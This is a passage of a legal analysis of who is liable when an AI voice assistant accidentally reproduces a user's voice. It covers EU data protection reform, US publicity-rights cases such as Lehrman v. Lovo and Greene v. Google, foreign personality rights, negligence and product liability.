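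The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company that could not identify the person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council dropped the change after the board and the EU's data protection supervisor objected. Part of the idea remains in a new Article 25a. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that pseudonymised data, from which a company has removed direct identifiers, would not be personal for a third party that could not identify anyone from it. A processor would remain bound by the GDPR. A developer that buys voice clips without names could try to rely on this article, but a voice can identify its speaker even without a name.

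For Ben, a new Article 88bis may matter more. It would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when developing or operating AI, and operating an assistant includes hearing bystanders. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group led by Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen disagrees, because the legitimate-interests test would still require companies' interests to be balanced against people's. His reading fits the structure of Article 6 better. But noyb is right that the safeguards the Council mentions, including the right to object, already exist. Ben could make little use of that right unless he knew the assistant had heard him.

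Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April that governments had rejected the provision, but by October they had restored it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports the provision and a new exception for sensitive data that appears incidentally in AI training. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a draft from two parliamentary committees that largely preserves existing safeguards for people's rights, so further changes are likely.

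The exception for incidental sensitive data would probably not help an assistant's deployer. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a May draft that the October text has replaced, stated that the exception should not cover data collected through prompts, such as Ana's speech to the assistant. The same draft would have allowed biometric checks of a claimed identity if the user had sole control of the biometric data or of the means needed for the check. A company that kept readable embeddings on its own servers would not qualify. Neither exception changes the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14).

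The Council would also require companies to notify regulators of a breach only if it was likely to result in a high risk, and would extend the deadline to 96 hours. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that the data protection authorities support these changes. Regulators would then hear about fewer isolated copies and be less likely to notice when several deployers had the same problem with one developer's model. If the UK kept its present rule, a company might have to report an incident in the UK but not in Ireland.

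Ana's access request could become easier to refuse. The May draft would have let a company reject a request if it could show abusive intent, such as wanting to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. Asking for a recording to find out what the assistant said should not count as abusive, even if she later sues.

The May draft would help her by extending Article 25 to processors, for their own processing, so a developer that rented out a speech model would also have to build in data protection. A regulator could then act against the developer over the model's design without first proving that the developer was a controller.

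## The right to control one's voice and the cases over AI voices

Biometric and data protection laws apply mainly when a company collects and encodes Ana's voice, while the right of publicity applies to how the company then uses it. Ana would usually have to prove that the voice was identifiably hers and that the defendant used it without her consent for a commercial purpose or some other advantage. In some states she would also have to prove that the defendant knew it was using her voice. These rules come from state statutes and court decisions. The United States has no general federal right of publicity, although the proposed NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over digital replicas.

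These rules are hard to apply to a voice copied by accident, because courts extended the right to cover imitated voices in cases about advertisers who wanted a famous singer and hired a soundalike instead.

### Midler and Waits

In the mid-1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency licensed the song, hired one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like the record as possible. In Midler v. Ford Motor Co. (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that a seller commits a wrong under California law when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court declined to hold that every imitation of a voice in an advertisement is unlawful.

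Tom Waits, who refused on principle to make commercials, won a similar case four years later. Frito-Lay's agency had hired a musician to imitate his gravelly singing in a radio advertisement for corn chips. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation for the imitation, including $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings. It added $2 million in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit upheld those sums in Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992).

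The award for hurt feelings helps Ana because it means a claimant can recover for more than lost fees. The rest of the Midler rule does not help her, because few people would recognize her voice, nobody set out to imitate it, and the four seconds of copied speech were not used to advertise anything.

The Midler decision also creates a difficulty for anyone suing over a synthetic voice. California's publicity statute covers the use of a person's "voice", but the Ninth Circuit held that it did not help Midler because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's. A deployer could argue that its assistant likewise only imitated Ana. Ana could fairly answer that the backing singer had a voice of her own, while the assistant derived the copied voice from Ana's speech a few moments earlier. California courts have not yet settled which description is right.

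### When a mistake is a defence

California Civil Code section 3344 applies when someone "knowingly" uses another person's voice on or in products, or to advertise or sell them. The claimant can recover the greater of her actual loss or $750, plus the defendant's profits from the use. A developer may know that its model occasionally copies users' voices without knowing that it has copied Ana's. The statute is more naturally read to require knowledge of the particular use, so it would not cover an isolated accident. If Ana complained and the company kept playing the clip in product demonstrations, the company would have that knowledge.

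Claimants have an easier case under California's judge-made common law. They need only show that the defendant used their identity to its advantage, "commercially or otherwise", and a mistake is no excuse. In Fairfield v. American Photocopy Equipment (1955), a company's advertising named a lawyer as a user of its photocopier, although he had returned the machine. He did not have to prove that the company meant to harm him. This is the most promising California rule for accidental voice copying, but only if a court treats the copied voice as Ana's own. If the court treats it as an imitation, the defendant will point out that Midler concerned deliberate imitation of a famous voice.

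New York has no common-law right of publicity, but sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law forbid using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. A claimant can obtain compensation without proving that the use was knowing. If it was, a jury can add exemplary damages to punish the defendant. The claimant must sue within one year.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, avoids the problem that Midler created. It defines a voice as a sound that listeners can readily attribute to a particular individual, whether actual or simulated. The Act forbids knowingly using a voice in advertising and knowingly making an unauthorised voice available to the public. It also makes suppliers liable for any tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation.

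The last of these provisions could reach a developer that never published a copy itself. A website that offers clones of named singers would probably meet the test. An assistant would not, because its primary purpose is to hold conversations in a preset voice. Ana's lawyer could point out that a speech-to-speech model relies on a general ability to reproduce voices, but that ability is not the model's primary purpose, and the developer tries to prevent it from copying users.

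Ana lives in Illinois, so the state's Right of Publicity Act would probably govern her claim. The Act lists voice as part of a person's identity and requires written consent before anyone uses that identity for a commercial purpose. It defines a commercial purpose as a public use or "holding out" of the identity in connection with selling, advertising or fundraising. The minimum award is $1,000. An amendment in force since January 2025 deals specifically with digital replicas, but it applies to people who knowingly distribute them to the public.

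| Law | Does a synthetic voice count? | Purpose required | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3344 | Doubtful since Midler | Use in products, or to advertise or sell | Yes |
| California common law | Yes for deliberate imitation of a well-known singer; otherwise unsettled | Any advantage to the defendant | Generally no |
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Yes, according to one federal judge | Advertising or trade | Only for exemplary damages |
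| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Yes | Advertising, or making the voice available to the public; for tools, the primary purpose test | Yes, for using or publishing a voice |
| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act | Probably; the 2025 amendment names digital replicas | Public use in selling, advertising or fundraising | Only under the 2025 amendment |

### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most detailed American decision on a cloned voice involves two working actors who are not famous. Linnea Sage sold recordings of her voice through Fiverr, a website for freelance work, for $400 in 2019, and Paul Lehrman sold recordings of his there for $1,200 in 2020. Both asked how the recordings would be used. Sage's buyer said they were test scripts for radio advertisements that nobody outside the company would hear, and Lehrman's said they were for academic research only.

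The buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration. In 2023, the actors heard a podcast about AI with a synthetic narrator. Lehrman's friends and colleagues thought the voice was his. The actors then found that Lovo was offering subscribers clones of their voices, his under the name "Kyle Snow" and hers under "Sally Coleman". According to the actors, Kyle Snow was the software's default voice and may have been used to narrate hundreds of thousands of projects.

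Lovo asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss all of the actors' claims. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, Oetken (2025) had to assume that the actors' account was true, and he allowed about half of the case to continue.

| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law | Continued | A digital clone can count as a person's voice |
| Breach of contract | Continued | Messages on Fiverr can form a binding written contract |
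| New York consumer protection law | Continued | Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Continued | Lovo played part of it to promote its product |
| Copyright, use of recordings in training | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain how training works |
| Copyright, the cloned voices | Dismissed | A new recording that imitates a voice does not infringe |
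| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed | The voices did not serve as trademarks, and a false claim to hold a licence is not false advertising under the federal statute |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and identified no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | New York's publicity statute displaces such claims |

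Lovo's main argument under the Civil Rights Law was that New York must have meant to exclude living people when it added digital replicas of dead performers to its legislation in 2021. Oetken replied that living people already had protection. New York's highest court had held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait", and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. He also found that Lovo could not avoid the law by giving the clones invented names. This reasoning would help Ana in New York, because she would not have to prove that the assistant replayed a recording of her.

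An assistant that reproduces a user's voice may not have used it "for purposes of trade," which New York courts take to mean a use that would draw trade to the firm, as Judge Oetken explained. Lovo sold the clones and put them in its advertisements and tutorials, whereas an unintended copy of a user's voice draws no customers and may drive some away.

Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late, since it had published the voices well over a year before. Oetken declined to dismiss on that ground. Unlike an old photograph left on a website, Lovo's software kept generating new clips in the actors' voices, and each could count as a fresh publication. If a model copied Ana's voice only once, she would have one year from that day to sue, but the period could keep restarting if the model had learned her voice and kept using it.

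In his consumer protection ruling, Oetken reasoned that Lovo's subscribers could themselves be liable under the Civil Rights Law for using the clones, so they had received less than Lovo had promised them. A business that rents a speech model and plays its output to customers could be in a similar position, so it cannot assume that only the developer is responsible for the voices the model produces.

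Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami explain in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* that the judge accepted that a voice can work like a trademark when it tells customers who is behind or endorses a product. The trademark claim failed because the actors' voices were the product itself. Most users' voices don't work like trademarks either. Ana's voice, for example, is neither a product nor a brand.

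The case may never reach a final ruling. The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken halted the case in May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on that request, because Lovo had filed for bankruptcy. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, so the actors may collect little even if they win.

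### Why copyright does not protect a voice

Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. The owner of a sound recording can stop others from duplicating the actual sounds or rearranging them into a new work, but under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, those rights do not extend to an independent recording of other sounds, even one that imitates the original. Lehrman and Sage alleged that Lovo's software reproduced the pitch, timbre, cadence and breathiness of their speech, not that it reproduced their recordings. Oetken therefore held that they were asking for copyright in their voices as such, which the Act does not provide.

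HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) notes that Lovo supported this position with the US Copyright Office's July 2024 report on digital replicas, in which the Office took the view that a replica of someone's voice alone does not infringe copyright.

The copy of Ana consists of words she never spoke, so copyright would not help her either. But if a model repeated a stretch of its training audio, as an early version of Moshi did, and that stretch came from a copyrighted recording, the owner could argue that the model had duplicated the actual sounds. Oetken left room for such a claim in a footnote, noting that an AI clone might conceivably generate a perfect copy of a recording.

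Copyright's exclusion of voices helps claimants. Federal copyright law overrides equivalent state claims, so if copyright covered voices, a defendant could use the Copyright Act to defeat a claim under state publicity law. Google tried this argument in 2026.

### Greene v. Google

David Greene hosted National Public Radio's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade. In January 2026, he sued Google in a California state court over NotebookLM, a product that turns a user's documents into a podcast presented by two synthetic hosts. He says that the default male host has his sound, tone, cadence and mannerisms, and that journalists and users noticed the resemblance.

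Mao and Stein's complaint in *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) makes four claims: violation of section 3344 through the use of Greene's voice, breach of the common-law right of publicity, unfair competition and unjust enrichment. Greene's lawyers allege that Google trained its software on recordings of him, deliberately made the host sound like him and installed no filter to prevent such imitation.

Google denies copying David Greene's voice. According to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*, a company spokesman said the voice came from a paid professional actor. The same summary says the lawsuit cites a forensic analysis that gave 53 to 60 percent confidence that Google had trained the voice on Greene's recordings. That is weak evidence, not much better than chance. If Google can produce the actor and the actor's recordings, Greene will have to prove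 that Google chose or adjusted the actor's voice to imitate his, because an actor is free to speak in his natural voice even if it resembles a broadcaster's.

In March, Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's real complaint was about the copying of his radio programmes, which is a matter for copyright. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent it back to state court in July. His order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), distinguishes between an AI system's inputs, such as recordings copied to train it, and its outputs. Greene's claims concerned an output, a synthetic host that sounded like him, and copyright does not cover a person's voice.

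Google relied on Laws v. Sony, in which copyright had overridden a singer's publicity claim that concerned only a sample from her record. Breyer reasoned that a recording can contain an entire performance but never an entire voice, because a speaker can always say something else in the same voice. He compared Greene's position to Midler's, with AI in place of the hired singer, and rejected Google's argument that the Midler decision applies only when a human imitates the voice.

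This reasoning helps Ana in one way: her complaint about the copy is clearly about an output, so copyright should not override it. But a comparison with Midler also suggests that AI speech is an imitation, which could hurt Ana under section 3344. Midler could not use that section because the voice in her case was an imitation. Breyer was deciding only which court should hear the case and did not address this point.

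Back in the state court, Google filed a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss claims as legally insufficient. The judge overruled it in October 2026, as Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. Greene can therefore pursue his claims, but no court has found that the voice is his.

Ana would find it easier to prove copying than Greene, who must show that a voice Google released as its own came from him. She can point to the assistant's switch from its preset voice to hers while her speech was in its context. But Greene alleges that Google chose his voice to attract podcast listeners, and Ana cannot make a similar claim because no one selected her voice.

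### Isbell v. Suno

The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery and two others sued Suno in a Boston federal court in August 2026. Suno generates songs from written requests. They say that when users type in an artist's name, Suno returns music that evokes that artist. Most earlier suits against the company alleged copyright infringement, but this one relies on publicity rights and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA).

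Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) quotes an allegation that goes beyond the songs, that Suno violated the musicians' rights by "encoding musicians' identities into its AI model". If a court accepted that encoding an identity in a commercial model is itself a use of that identity, Ana might have a claim against a developer that trained on her recordings, even before the model spoke in her voice. The argument is more plausible under California's statute, which covers use "in" products, than in Illinois, where the use must be public.

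In early November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. According to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), it argued that the user, not Suno, writes the prompt, that its software replaces artists' names with genre descriptions, and that nobody owns a style. Suno also argues that the First Amendment protects using an artist's name to describe a style, according to *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026).

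On 24 November, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint with sixteen more musicians and estates, including The Chicks. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, explains that the additions address one of Suno's objections, that the original four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where none of them lived. The plaintiffs also challenge Suno's latest model, which the company says it built only from licensed music. They argue that a record label's licence for a recording does not include the artist's identity. They allege that the model still accepts their names, and that a request for "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics.

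Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's request the next day "in light of" the amended complaint. The denial was procedural, as The Tokyo Ticker reports, though some coverage treated it as a victory for the musicians. Suno had attacked the original complaint, which the amended one had replaced, and it can make its arguments again. The court has not yet decided whether Suno used anybody's identity.

Other rights owners are making similar claims. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Presley's estate sued Suno in November over his name, image and likeness as well as copyright. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* describes a separate suit by the owners of Eminem's music rights and reports that the two sets of plaintiffs are demanding hundreds of millions of dollars.

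Suno's argument about prompts would not work against Ana, because she did not request her own voice and the companies could not blame the copy on a user's instruction. But they could argue that, because she did not request it, nobody used her voice. "Use" suggests employing something for a purpose, and an assistant that switches to the wrong voice by mistake does not obviously do that.

### The four variants

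When only Ana hears the copy, her claim is weak on almost every element. She recognises the voice, but the voice must be identifiable to show that other people would connect it with her, and no one else heard it. The Illinois Act covers only public uses, and Tennessee's provision on advertising covers only uses directed at someone other than the person whose voice it is. The copy did not help sell the assistant to Ana, who was already using it, and she has lost no fee. Her remaining harm is the shock of hearing herself, but publicity law compensates distress only when the defendant has also used her identity in a way the law forbids.

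Ana's claim is stronger when a customer hears the voice. Suppose her employer puts the assistant on a sales call and it quotes a price in her voice. A customer who has dealt with her before may well recognise her and trust the offer because it seems to come from her. The voice is also being used to try to sell something. The business making the call may be a more natural defendant than the developer, since it is seeking the sale.

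Even so, four seconds might not be enough. New York courts excuse incidental uses of a person's identity, those too minor or fleeting to have commercial importance, and judges elsewhere could do the same. The business would also argue that it wanted to sell in the preset voice and gained nothing from the change. Ana's claim would be much stronger if the fault recurred on many calls, or if the business noticed that customers responded well to her voice and did not fix the fault. If the business kept using her voice after she complained, it could no longer call the use an accident.

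Ben has a stronger argument than Ana on consent because he accepted no terms. In his variant, though, only Ana hears the copy. She may recognise him, but one colleague is unlikely to count as the public, and the copy isn't used to sell her anything. If a customer heard the copy instead, Ben would have roughly the same claim as Ana, with fewer contractual obstacles.

A stranger who hears Ana's voice in another session almost certainly cannot identify her. This need not defeat her claim, because statements from people in their industry were enough for Lehrman and Sage to show recognition at the early ruling. Ana could play a recording to friends or colleagues and ask whose voice it was. The reason the assistant produced her voice would matter more. If the model produced a similar voice by chance, it did not use her identity. If it had learned her voice in training and regularly spoke in it,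 the service would start to resemble Lovo's, except that nobody had given the clone a name. An account mix-up that exposed her voice once would be closer to a data breach than to a commercial use.

### Whether an ordinary voice has a price

The law only partly supports the argument that companies will make against someone like Ana, which is that the right of publicity protects the commercial value of fame and her voice has none. New York passed its statute in 1903 because of Abigail Roberson, an unknown young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertisements without her permission. The state's highest court had ruled that she had no remedy.

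Voices that are not famous are becoming more commercially valuable. Lovo paid for recordings by actors most listeners could not name, then built products from them. Greene's lawyers describe a trade in licences for AI voices. Their examples are celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow, but developers also need pleasant, unfamiliar voices. A voice that can be made to say anything is worth more to a company than a single recording, because it can replace the speaker in every later job.

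An ordinary person's identity can be especially valuable to people who know her. In Fraley v. Facebook (2011), a federal judge in California let ordinary users sue under section 3344 after Facebook showed their names and pictures to their friends in advertisements for products they had "liked". Facebook had told advertisers that a friend's recommendation was worth more than a standard advertisement. Ana's voice could have similar value on a call with her regular customers, though not to the general public.

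However, market value would not be enough to win most claims about accidental copies. It helps Ana prove a loss, but she would still have to show that a company used her voice for a commercial purpose and, in some states, that it did so knowingly. A four-second licence would also be very cheap, so the minimum awards of $750 in California and $1,000 in Illinois would help her more than any estimate of what her voice could earn. Market value matters most if a later model learns her voice and the developer offers it to paying customers, because the developer would then have acquired for free the kind of asset that Lovo bought from Sage for $400.

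### Personality rights in other countries

Several other countries protect the voice as part of a person's personality as well as a source of income. This can make it easier for people to sue if they are not famous or cannot prove that the defendant was advertising something. However, the decisions on AI voices so far concern deliberate copying.

In August 2025, a regional court in Berlin ruled for a well-known dubbing actor against a YouTuber who had used an AI voice that closely resembled the actor's to narrate two videos, which also promoted the YouTuber's online shop. The court awarded €4,000, an estimate of what a licence would have cost. German law treats such a fee as the return of a gain the defendant had no right to, so a claimant can recover it without proving fault. Ana would still have to show that the deployer gained something people normally pay for. If she wanted only an order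 to prevent a repetition, she would not have to prove fault or a market price.

China's Civil Code gives a person's voice much of the protection it gives their image, including against uses that are not for profit. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court decided a case brought by a voice actor surnamed Yin. A media company had commissioned audiobook recordings from Yin and passed them to a software company, which used them to create a text-to-speech voice. The court held that the right to one's voice covers an AI version if listeners can connect it with the person. It ordered the two companies to pay 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, but awarded nothing against the businesses that had distributed or used the product without fault. A deployer that rented a model with no reason to suspect a problem might also avoid damages on this basis.

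Indian courts have acted quickly for celebrities. In July 2024, the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh a temporary order against companies offering tools that could turn any recording into an imitation of his voice. The judge considered supplying such a tool a violation of Singh's personality rights. Like Tennessee's rule on tools, this reasoning fits services built for imitation and would be hard to extend to an assistant that copies a user by mistake.

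The Tokyo District Court took a similar view in September 2026, in a case about more than 180 TikTok videos that used an AI clone of a popular anime actor's voice. The Tokyo Ticker explains that the actor lost because the videos had already disappeared, so the court had nothing to order removed. The judges nevertheless stated that a voice symbolises an individual's personality as a portrait does, and that exploiting its commercial appeal without permission can infringe publicity rights. That would protect a popular actor better than an office worker, because the test still depends on the voice's power to attract customers.

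## Who is at fault when nobody intended the copy

Publicity claims fit the accident badly because nobody chose to use Ana's voice. A company can be negligent without wanting the result or even noticing it, and some laws make a company liable even if it took reasonable care. But claims that depend little on the company's state of mind usually have some other strict condition, often a particular kind of injury, and Ana's injury is the weakest part of her case.

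### What each claim requires

| State of mind | Claims | Does an accidental copy fit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Defective products; compensation under New York's publicity statute; deceptive practices under federal consumer law | Yes, but the other conditions are hard to meet |
| Negligence: a lack of reasonable care | Ordinary negligence; defamation of a private person; BIPA's lower damages tier; GDPR compensation, where the company has to disprove fault | Often |
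| Recklessness: ignoring a known, serious risk | False light; infliction of emotional distress; BIPA's higher tier | Only if the company knew of the fault and did little about it |
| Knowledge | California's section 3344; most of Tennessee's ELVIS Act; Illinois's rule on distributing digital replicas | Not for the first copy |
| Intent | Fraud; deliberate imitation of a well-known singer | No |

A company that first learns of the fault from Ana's complaint was at most negligent. If it then leaves the product unchanged and the assistant copies a user's voice again, a jury could find the company reckless.

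### A published warning as evidence

Negligence covers only risks that a reasonable company would have foreseen. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove what a company foresaw, but OpenAI's published system card for GPT-4o describes accidental copying of users and, in the same passage, warns that voice generation could increase fraud through impersonation. The fraud warning concerns deliberate misuse, such as uploading a clip of someone and asking the model to speak in that voice, so it is weaker evidence that OpenAI expected accidental copying to lead to fraud.

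US evidence rules generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. If Ana sued a different developer, she could also use OpenAI's warning to show that the industry knew of the risk, but not to prove that the other developer's model had the same fault.

One court has treated warnings of this kind as relevant. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking with chatbots on the Character.AI app, killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let her negligence claim proceed, partly because she had alleged in detail that the defendants knew the risks. The court cited, among others, her allegation that Google employees had warned in a published research paper that people read too much meaning into a model's text.

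A developer would reply that the same system card shows it took care, because the card also describes the extra training, the classifier and the outside testing. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, and a developer that finds a fault, measures it and builds a check has a respectable defence. That defence depends on whether the check was running in the product Ana used.

Publishing a risk is also different from warning the user about it. The Florida court explained that, under state law, someone who already knows a product's dangers cannot blame a missing warning for her injury. Few users read system cards, so publishing the risk there probably would not defeat a claim by Ana. She would still have to prove that a warning inside the product would have changed her behaviour, perhaps by leading her to keep the assistant off customer calls.

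If plaintiffs can quote safety reports in court, company lawyers may advise publishing less. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses a similar problem with repairs. It stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies do not hesitate to fix things. The rule would cover a classifier that a developer added after Ana's incident, but not a warning that the developer published before it.

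A company would gain little protection by staying silent in this case. Plaintiffs can demand its internal test records. OpenAI and Moshi's developers also both published the risk in 2024, so a later developer should have known of it. The worry about discouraging disclosure is more serious for faults that only one company has found.

### Duty and breach

To win a negligence claim, Ana has to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm the law compensates.

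The duty is probably the easiest of these. Garcia argued that the companies had a special relationship with her son, but she conceded that they never had custody of him and cited no authority for extending the idea to control over an app. The Florida court found a duty on the broader ground that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk they could control. Illinois courts similarly weigh how foreseeable and likely an injury is against the burden of preventing it. This kind of duty does not depend on a contract, so a company could also owe it to Ben.

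The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The court was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. A company would have even more trouble explaining what it meant to express through a change of voice that nobody chose.

For breach, American lawyers often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

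B < P × L

The invented service gives ten million replies a day and copies a user's voice ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If one copy in a thousand costs somebody $10,000, the expected loss is $36,500 a year, or a thousandth of a cent for each of the year's 3.65 billion replies. On these numbers, a check is worth running only if it costs less than that per reply.

Judges rarely calculate so literally, and a classifier has added value because it also blocks deliberate cloning. But the example shows why a single copy does not prove carelessness. Ana's case on breach would be strong against a company that never tested for a published fault, or that saw its check fail and carried on, but much weaker against one whose well-tested classifier missed one reply.

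### Why the harm may not count

Negligence law has no equivalent of BIPA's fixed sums. If only Ana hears the copy, her harm is shock and a sense of having lost control of her voice. In Schweihs v. Chase Home Finance (2016), contractors working for a mortgage lender entered a woman's house while she was at home. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she could not recover for negligently caused distress without a physical injury or impact at the time. A voice in Ana's headphones is unlikely to count as either. Some states are less strict, but many of them still require serious distress.

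A claim for intentional or reckless infliction of distress is not subject to the impact requirement in Illinois, but it requires outrageous conduct. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's claim of this kind, reasoning that such conduct typically involves offensive physical contact and that the chatbot's messages were directed at her son rather than at her. Four seconds of accidental mimicry would be a far weaker basis for the claim.

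Illinois law compensates for an increased risk of future harm only when there is also a present injury, so Ana's fear of what might happen next is not enough. European law is more favorable to her, since courts applying the GDPR can compensate a well-founded fear of misuse.

Under the economic loss rule, which Illinois adopted in Moorman v. National Tank (1982), people generally cannot recover lost money through a negligence claim unless they also suffered an injury or property damage. If Ana lost a commission because the call annoyed a customer, she might still have no negligence claim.

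### When a customer believes the voice

A false light claim lets a person recover damages from someone who has presented them to the public in a false and highly offensive way. Ana might bring one over words she never said, but in Illinois she would have to prove that the defendant knew the impression was false or recklessly disregarded that risk. One customer is not normally the public, although Illinois courts have sometimes accepted a smaller audience that has a special relationship to the plaintiff, such as her colleagues. New York, Texas and Florida do not recognise false light claims.

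Whether the copy is highly offensive would also depend on what it says. Agreeing to a price is not highly offensive, but a confession or a racist remark might be. So might an invented bereavement, like the one the car dealers' assistant described to its caller, if it came in a real employee's voice.

A defamation claim may suit Ana better because one listener is enough and a private person generally has to prove only negligence. In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the US Supreme Court accepted that an invented quotation can damage the reputation of the person quoted. Ana's position would be similar if the assistant insulted a customer in her voice and the customer reasonably believed she was speaking.

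If the assistant quotes a wrong price, the main claim belongs to the customer, who was misled. The customer can't claim fraud because nobody meant to deceive, but may be able to claim negligent misrepresentation. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable on that ground after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay.

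That ruling suggests that the business that put the assistant on the call is liable, even if it did not know of the fault. American courts often limit negligent misrepresentation claims to those against businesses that supply information for others to rely on, so a US customer might do better to claim the quoted price under contract law. The customer should not be able to hold Ana to an agreement she never made, but Ana may have to prove that the voice was not hers.

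### If a criminal gets hold of the clip

Suppose a recording of the call leaks and a thief uses it to impersonate Ana to her bank. The recording would be long enough to clone her voice, since some cloning systems need only three seconds of speech.

Ana would first have to prove that the thief used this recording and not her voicemail greeting or a video online. The leaked session would also contain her real speech, which is a longer and better sample than the four copied seconds, so her complaint would mostly be about poor data security, and the accidental copy would add little to it.

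A crime can also break the chain of causation, because courts often treat a criminal's free choice as the real cause of the loss. An exception applies when the crime is the danger that made the defendant's conduct careless. OpenAI's warning about impersonation fraud would help Ana use this exception, particularly against a company that left recordings of its users unprotected. The warning would help less if the customer had recorded the call and posted it online.

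OpenAI is making a version of the causation argument in suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*) and could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A company in Ana's case could likewise argue that it had never heard of the thief. But foreseeability usually concerns the type of harm, so the harm could be foreseeable even if the company did not know who the thief was.

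### Whether the assistant is a product in US law

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she does have to show that a defective product injured her. Her claim therefore depends on whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely used summary of American law, defines products as tangible goods but includes other things if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods.

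Courts applying California law disagree about whether apps are products, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. In K.G.M. v. Meta, the judge dismissed the product claims because a social media platform is intangible and everyone uses it differently. The negligence claims went ahead, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. In Neville v. Snap, another judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. The federal court handling many similar suits examines each feature separately.

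In Garcia's case, the Florida court treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Ana's complaint is about the sound of the reply, so it concerns the design. A customer misled by a price is complaining at least partly about the content of the conversation.

Courts have not tested that line much. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that Garcia's case settled before any ruling on the merits and that courts have adopted no general theory of when AI is defective. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories may offer false hope. OpenAI still maintains that ChatGPT is not a product. The question may return in California, where a court in February 2026 joined twelve suits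 over psychological harm from ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review.

If the assistant is a product, the defect should not be hard to prove. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits in light of safer alternatives. Ordinary users do not expect to hear their own voices from an assistant, and a classifier is an obvious alternative design. But safety usually means freedom from physical injury or property damage, and the economic loss rule applies here too. Strict liability would therefore spare Ana from proving breach, but it would not solve her problem with harm.

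### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles that software is a product under EU law, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It covers products first marketed after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. The 1985 rules still govern an assistant marketed by that date, unless an update changes it so substantially that it counts as new.

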